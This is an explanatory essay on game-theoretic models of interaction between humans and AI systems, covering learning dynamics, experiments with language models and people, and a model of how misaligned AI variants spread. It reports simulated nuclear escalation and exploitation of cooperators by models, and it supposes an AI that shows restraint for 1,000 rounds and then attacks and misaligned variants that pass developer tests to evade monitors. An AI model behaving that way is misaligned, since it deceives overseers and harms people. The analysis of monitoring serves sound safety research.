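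Players can instead respond to the opponent's whole record. In matching pennies, the long-run frequency of each move then approaches one half. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which the frequencies never settle, because the players go through longer and longer runs of each move. The game amounts to rock-paper-scissors with 1 point for the winner and nothing for a loser or a tie. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game if it reacts only to current play and ignores the other players' payoffs. This matters for humans and AI because humans may not know the AI system's payoffs.

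Developers face a version of this problem when they train language models by having them compete. In some methods, a model plays against another version of itself, and the version whose answer people prefer wins. At equilibrium, the model's answers win at least half of their comparisons with any rival's. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, distinguish methods that bring the average of all the versions produced in training close to equilibrium from methods that bring the last version close to it. This matters because a developer usually releases a single version, which may not be near equilibrium even if the average is, just as every move in the pennies example was predictable although the average was perfectly balanced.

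The duality gap measures the remaining distance from equilibrium. It is the most a rival could score against the model minus the least the model could score against a rival. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with a win scoring 1 and a loss −1. An opponent who always plays paper averages 0.25 and the player averages −0.25, so the gap is 0.5. The gap is zero only at equilibrium. A small gap in such training means that no rival's answers would be much more popular than the model's. It doesn't mean that the model is in equilibrium with its users in any other respect.

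The best-known positive result is by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993). In their setting, two players repeat a game without end. Each begins with beliefs about the other's strategy for the entire game, updates them by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response. If each gives some positive probability to the strategy the other is really using, their predictions become accurate, and their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. (The exact condition is a little weaker: neither may rule out anything that could in fact happen.)

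The condition is hard to meet because a repeated game has infinitely many strategies. John Nachbar later showed that both players can rarely meet it at the same time, since the best response to a wide range of strategies tends to lie outside that range. Even when they do meet it, they may learn too late. Suppose humans are 99 percent sure that an AI system will show restraint as long as they do, and think there is a 1 percent chance that it will do so for 1,000 rounds and then attack. The system would behave the same way for 1,000 rounds in either case, so peace during those rounds would not change the 1 percent estimate.

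### How people depart from equilibrium

In one guessing game, each member of a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, because if everyone picked the same higher number, one of them could win outright by picking a lower one. In experiments, most people pick numbers far above 0.

Level-k reasoning explains this by assuming that people think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and picks two thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments, many first guesses were near 33 and 22.

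Quantal response, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, assumes instead that people make mistakes, and make costly ones less often. If attack brings a player d more than restraint on average, the player attacks with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−λd)),

where λ measures how carefully the player chooses. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, d is 1 whatever the other player does. Players therefore attack half the time if λ is 0, 73 percent of the time if it is 1, and 95 percent of the time if it is 3. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player correctly anticipates how often the others err, whereas level-k players are usually wrong about each other.

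Other people's errors also change what a careful player should do. If one in ten members of the group picks at random and everyone else knows this, the best number x for the careful players solves

x = ⅔ × (0.9x + 0.1 × 50),

which gives about 8. A player who picks 0 because it is the Nash equilibrium will probably lose.

### Language models playing each other

A repeated prisoner's dilemma offers a simple test of strategic play. Players should cooperate more when the game is likely to last, because they have more to lose if cooperation breaks down. People do this, but older language models did not, according to the review of earlier work in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026). Pairs of GPT-3.5 agents cooperated often, but their cooperation hardly changed with the chance of another round. GPT-4 also did not respond to that chance, and it tended not to forgive a single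 defection. Much simpler learning programs did respond to the chance of another round.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a tournament in which language models played against 240 classical strategies. The models matched or beat the best of these, including tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. A model that does well against fixed strategies can find good responses to them, but two such models might not settle on an equilibrium when they play each other.

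*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an earlier tournament with nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile surroundings, which harmed them greatly. Cooperating with a player who always defects is not a best response, so at least those models were out of equilibrium.

Payne then put three newer models in charge of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

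| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The win counts exclude games in which a model played a copy of itself. Full nuclear war was rare, and Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent accidents.

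Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play more than any other model's. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Theory predicts that players will attack in a known last round, but also that this will unravel back to an attack in the first round, as an earlier section explained. Half of the 12 games with deadlines lasted until the final turns or close to them, so the models either did not reason back to the first round or did not act on that reasoning. The comparison between games with and without deadlines is rough because their scenarios also differed and there were few games.

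No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. If the game was chicken, where each pure equilibrium requires one side to yield, this would suggest that the models failed to reach equilibrium. But the simulation always produced a winner, and a player that cares only about winning gains little by conceding. Without knowing the payoffs, one can't tell whether the models played badly or were playing a different game from the one Payne had in mind.

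Their forecasts are more informative. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Under deadlines, the forecasts sometimes failed completely. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a massive nuclear attack. Players who misjudge each other this badly can be in equilibrium only by accident.

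### People playing against AI systems

People's prior expectations of an AI system affect how they play against it. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the guessing game in groups of three for a prize of £3. Each student played once against two other students and once against two chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2.

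Students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the chatbots. The share who picked the equilibrium number, 0, was 4.2 percent against people and 15.3 percent against the chatbots. Of the 11 students who picked 0 against the chatbots, six said they expected the chatbots to reason their way to 0, and four expected them to cooperate by picking 0 so that everyone would share the prize.

The students who played the Nash equilibrium were wrong about their opponents, since both chatbots picked 50. They still won, because any guess below 50 wins against two guesses of 50 in a group of three, but so did a student who guessed 49. The experiment shows that some people expect AI systems to reason their way to the equilibrium, and that they can be badly mistaken without losing as a result.

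The evidence for a general shift toward lower guesses is weaker. Students always faced people first, so some may have guessed lower against the chatbots because they'd had more time to think. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session that began with the three-person game, the difference in average guesses fell to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant. They also report that students with strong strategic reasoning were more likely to pick 0 against the chatbots, but give the size of that group as 12 in one place and 17 in another.

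Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. In each round, both players got 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. Each person played seven games, and after each round the game continued with probability 0.8.

| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which the participant cooperated |
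|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | About 77% |

By the earlier formula for repeated games, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if β is at least (37 − 30)/(37 − 17), or 0.35. Here β is 0.8, so both lasting cooperation and lasting defection are equilibria. Chat didn't change the payoffs, so it seems to have worked by helping people select the better equilibrium. One conversation was enough, and Anwar and Georgalos think this is because the model was predictable. It cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first.

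Several earlier experiments found that people cooperate less with machines than with each other, which researchers call the machine penalty. Anwar and Georgalos found no such penalty when players could chat. The AI partner's 8-point advantage was borderline statistically significant, and in the last three games it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

People also used different strategies against the AI system than against other people. With chat before every round, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat against another person and unconditional cooperation against the AI system, each at 40 percent. GPT-5.2 played roughly tit-for-tat. Always cooperating is a best response to tit-for-tat in this game, since it brings 30/(1 − 0.8) = 150 points on average, compared with 105 for always defecting.

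But tit-for-tat is not a best response to someone who always cooperates. A partner who defected in every round against such a person would average 185 points instead of 150. If these people would have cooperated no matter what, they were not in a Nash equilibrium with GPT-5.2, and their good results depended on it not exploiting them. Anwar and Georgalos point out that the evidence can't settle whether they would have, because cooperation broke down so rarely that unconditional cooperators and people who would have retaliated behaved much the same.

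When partners did defect, people carried out their threats of punishment only about half the time. If a threat means permanent defection, a partner who steadily defects earns 105 points when the victim carries out the threat and 185 when the victim doesn't. The threat therefore deters a calculating partner only if the victim carries it out more than 44 percent of the time, a rate the participants barely exceeded.

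People may also treat a partner differently just because they think it is an AI system. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested this with 2,234 people in groups of three. Each group had ten rounds to divide 12 points, and any two members could agree on a split without the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but people made all the decisions, and nobody could see their own label.

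Game theory is little help in predicting who will end up in the deal. If two players agree on 6 points each, the third can offer one of them 7 and keep 5, and any other split is open to a similar counteroffer. But the theory gives no reason for a label to matter when it changes neither the rules nor the payoffs.

In groups with both labels, players with the AI label earned about 18 percent less per round. They took part in 83.5 percent of final agreements, compared with 88.2 percent for players with the human label. Most of the earnings gap came from worse terms within agreements, and it persisted even when all three players agreed. Telling participants that the AI acted on behalf of a human made little difference, and the gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

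The experiment doesn't show how AI systems bargain. It also doesn't show whether participants thought the AI deserved less or expected it to accept less. Either way, an analyst who assumed, as the Nash bargaining solution does, that players in identical positions get equal shares would have predicted the wrong division.

### Which AI variants persist

An AI system that does badly in a game may not get the chance to learn. Its developer may retrain or retire it, or customers may leave for a competitor. In 1973 the biologist John Maynard Smith and the mathematician George Price introduced a concept for this kind of process. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. Let E(s, m) be the payoff to a player using s against one using m. Then s is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative m, either

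E(s, s) > E(m, s),

or the two are equal and E(s, m) > E(m, m).

The second condition applies when the newcomer does as well against the established strategy as that strategy does against itself. The established strategy must then do better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself. Every evolutionarily stable strategy forms a Nash equilibrium when everyone uses it, but not every Nash equilibrium strategy is evolutionarily stable.

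The game of chicken from the first section illustrates this. If everyone attacks with probability one half, always attacking and always yielding both earn 1.5, the same as the mixture, so no individual has a reason to randomize. Against a newcomer who always attacks, the mixture earns 0.5, while another constant attacker would earn 0. Against a newcomer who always yields, the mixture earns 2.5, while another constant yielder would earn 2. The mixture is therefore evolutionarily stable.

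Mohseni's condition for the spread of misaligned AI variants, from an earlier section, is a test of this kind. A rare misaligned variant spreads if its expected sanction, qf, is smaller than a, the share that aligned variants give to humans. Here q is the probability that monitors catch the misaligned variant, and f is the fraction of its resources they then take.

If a is 0.1, aligned variants keep 0.90 of their resources each round. If monitors catch 10 percent of misaligned variants and take 40 percent of the resources of those they catch, the expected sanction is 0.04, so misaligned variants keep 0.96 on average. The ratio of misaligned to aligned variants then grows by about 6.7 percent a round, and misaligned variants that start at 1 percent of the population become the majority after about 71 rounds. If monitors caught 30 percent instead, the expected sanction would be 0.12, and the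 ratio would halve about every 31 rounds.

If the monitors come from the AI population, the tipping point described earlier means that populations of aligned variants and populations of misaligned variants can both be stable, much like the two equilibria of an assurance game. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing the monitors from outside the population they watch.

A "sanction" in this model can be any loss, including the loss of customers. Customers could also reward aligned variants. In the first example, giving those variants 7 percent more resources would be enough to stop the misaligned ones from spreading. A developer who retires a misaligned model takes away all its resources, so f is 1, and catching just over 10 percent of misaligned variants in each round is enough to stop the spread.

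One objection is that developers choose which models to copy, which makes the process more like dog breeding than natural selection. Breeders can favour a trait that would be a handicap in the wild. Mohseni accepts the comparison and counts the developers' choice as one of the sanctions. But breeders can select only for traits they can observe. If misaligned variants learn to pass the developer's tests, q falls, and deliberate selection favours variants that look aligned.

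### When people stop checking

Whether users notice problems depends on how carefully they check an AI system's work. Hila models this as a game among users in which the AI system is a tool. Each user either checks the output where it matters or delegates and accepts whatever looks good enough. Hila argues that users in a large society face a prisoner's dilemma, because careful work benefits everyone but only the person who checks makes the effort.

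Hila doesn't assign numbers, but a made-up example can illustrate the incentives. Suppose 100 people use each other's work, each gets 10 points times the share of people who check, and checking takes 2 points of effort. If everyone checks, each person gets 8 points. Anyone who delegates instead saves 2 points and loses only 0.1, so delegating is the dominant strategy, but if everyone delegates, each person gets 0. In a team of four, a member who stops checking saves 2 points but loses 2.5, so checking is the dominant strategy. This fits Hila's view that small groups can maintain good standards more easily.

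Small groups may not keep checking, however. In what Hila calls delegation lock-in, careful users start to delegate because most others already do and they can't keep up. If the team of four lost 1 point per member for being slower than its competitors, checking would in effect lose 3 points and gain only 2.5, so each member would delegate too. Errors spread, and people gradually lose the skill to spot them, which makes it harder to return to checking.

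Hila describes two other outcomes. In "stratified assurance", a lasting minority of users who care about accuracy or understanding keeps checking. In "high-integrity provenance", institutions impose rules on disclosure, sources and audits. In the example, a penalty of more than 1.9 points for unchecked work would make checking dominant among the 100 users. If audits caught only one case in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 19 points.

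Hila's model is conceptual and includes no measurements showing that real users are in a prisoner's dilemma. Many people check AI output because they would suffer the consequences of a mistake themselves, as a lawyer would after filing a document with invented cases. The dilemma is more plausible when errors would harm strangers.

Combining the two models, which neither Hila nor Mohseni does, suggests a further danger: misaligned variants could spread if too many users stop checking. Suppose users would catch 20 percent of misaligned variants in each round if everyone checked, and developers retired every variant caught. The expected sanction would be 0.2, twice the 0.1 that aligned variants give away. If more than half of the users stopped checking and detection fell in proportion, the sanction would drop below 0.1, and misaligned variants would begin to spread.

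### Relaxing Nash's assumption with δ-rationality

Some theorists respond to imperfect players by changing the payoffs rather than the idea of equilibrium. Tang and Xu (2025), in *AI Plays?*, expect a society that mixes highly rational AI agents with less rational humans. They split what drives a player's behaviour into U, the player's true payoff, and D, a distortion such as anger. The player acts to maximize

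p = δU + (1 − δ)D,

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the player's degree of rationality. With δ = 1 for everyone, the model is the standard one. Nash's existence proof carries over for any values of δ, since p is just another payoff.

In one example, two friends play a prisoner's dilemma with true payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and each feels guilt worth −1 for defecting. Each player gives weight δ to the true payoffs and 1 − δ to guilt. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 4δ − (1 − δ), or 5δ − 1, while cooperating is worth 3δ. Cooperation is dominant for a player whose δ is below one half. Two such players get true payoffs of 3 each, while two fully rational players (δ = 1) get 1 each. If an AI system with δ = 1 meets a person with δ = 0.4, the AI system defects and gets a true payoff of 4, while the person cooperates and gets 0.

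Irrationality can also help the irrational player. In one version of chicken, anger makes driving straight more valuable to a player. If it adds enough value, that player will drive straight whatever the other driver does, so the other driver's best response is to swerve.

The proposal usefully separates what people will do from what is good for them, but it relaxes Nash's assumptions only modestly. Payoffs in standard game theory can already include guilt or anger. Players still choose best responses, and Tang and Xu assume that everyone knows everyone's δ, so the model doesn't cover the errors of prediction in Payne's simulations. A more serious problem is that a modeller who can choose D freely can make almost any behaviour an equilibrium after the fact. Quantal response has a similar weakness. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed in 2008 that it can fit any pattern of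 choices in a single game if there are no limits on how errors are distributed.

### What would count as a good fit

To test an equilibrium model, researchers therefore have to measure the payoffs separately, state the prediction in advance, and then change a condition of the game. The high cooperation with GPT-5.2 fits the cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game, but it would also fit if GPT-5.2 cooperated out of habit. Lowering the chance of another round from 0.8 to 0.3 would distinguish these explanations. Lasting cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium, because 0.3 is below the threshold of 0.35, but a habit of cooperating would persist. People's choices in the race experiment described earlier failed a test of this type, because they barely changed when the risk increased greatly.

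Mixed equilibria allow an even sharper test. If Row's payoff for attacking alone in chicken rises from 3 to 4, Column's probability of attacking in the mixed equilibrium must rise from one half to two thirds to keep Row indifferent between its two actions. Row's own behaviour stays the same. In experiments with similar games, however, people usually change their behaviour when their own payoffs change, as quantal response predicts but Nash equilibrium does not.

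Researchers can also measure how far each side is from a best response. They can fix one side's observed strategy, search for the best reply, and compare that reply's payoff with what the other side got. For a tit-for-tat player facing someone who always cooperates, the shortfall in Anwar and Georgalos's game is 35 points out of a possible 185. With AI systems, researchers can run this search thousands of times against the same model. They can also record each side's forecast before every move, as Payne did, to tell whether a player chose badly given its forecast or chose well but misjudged its opponent.
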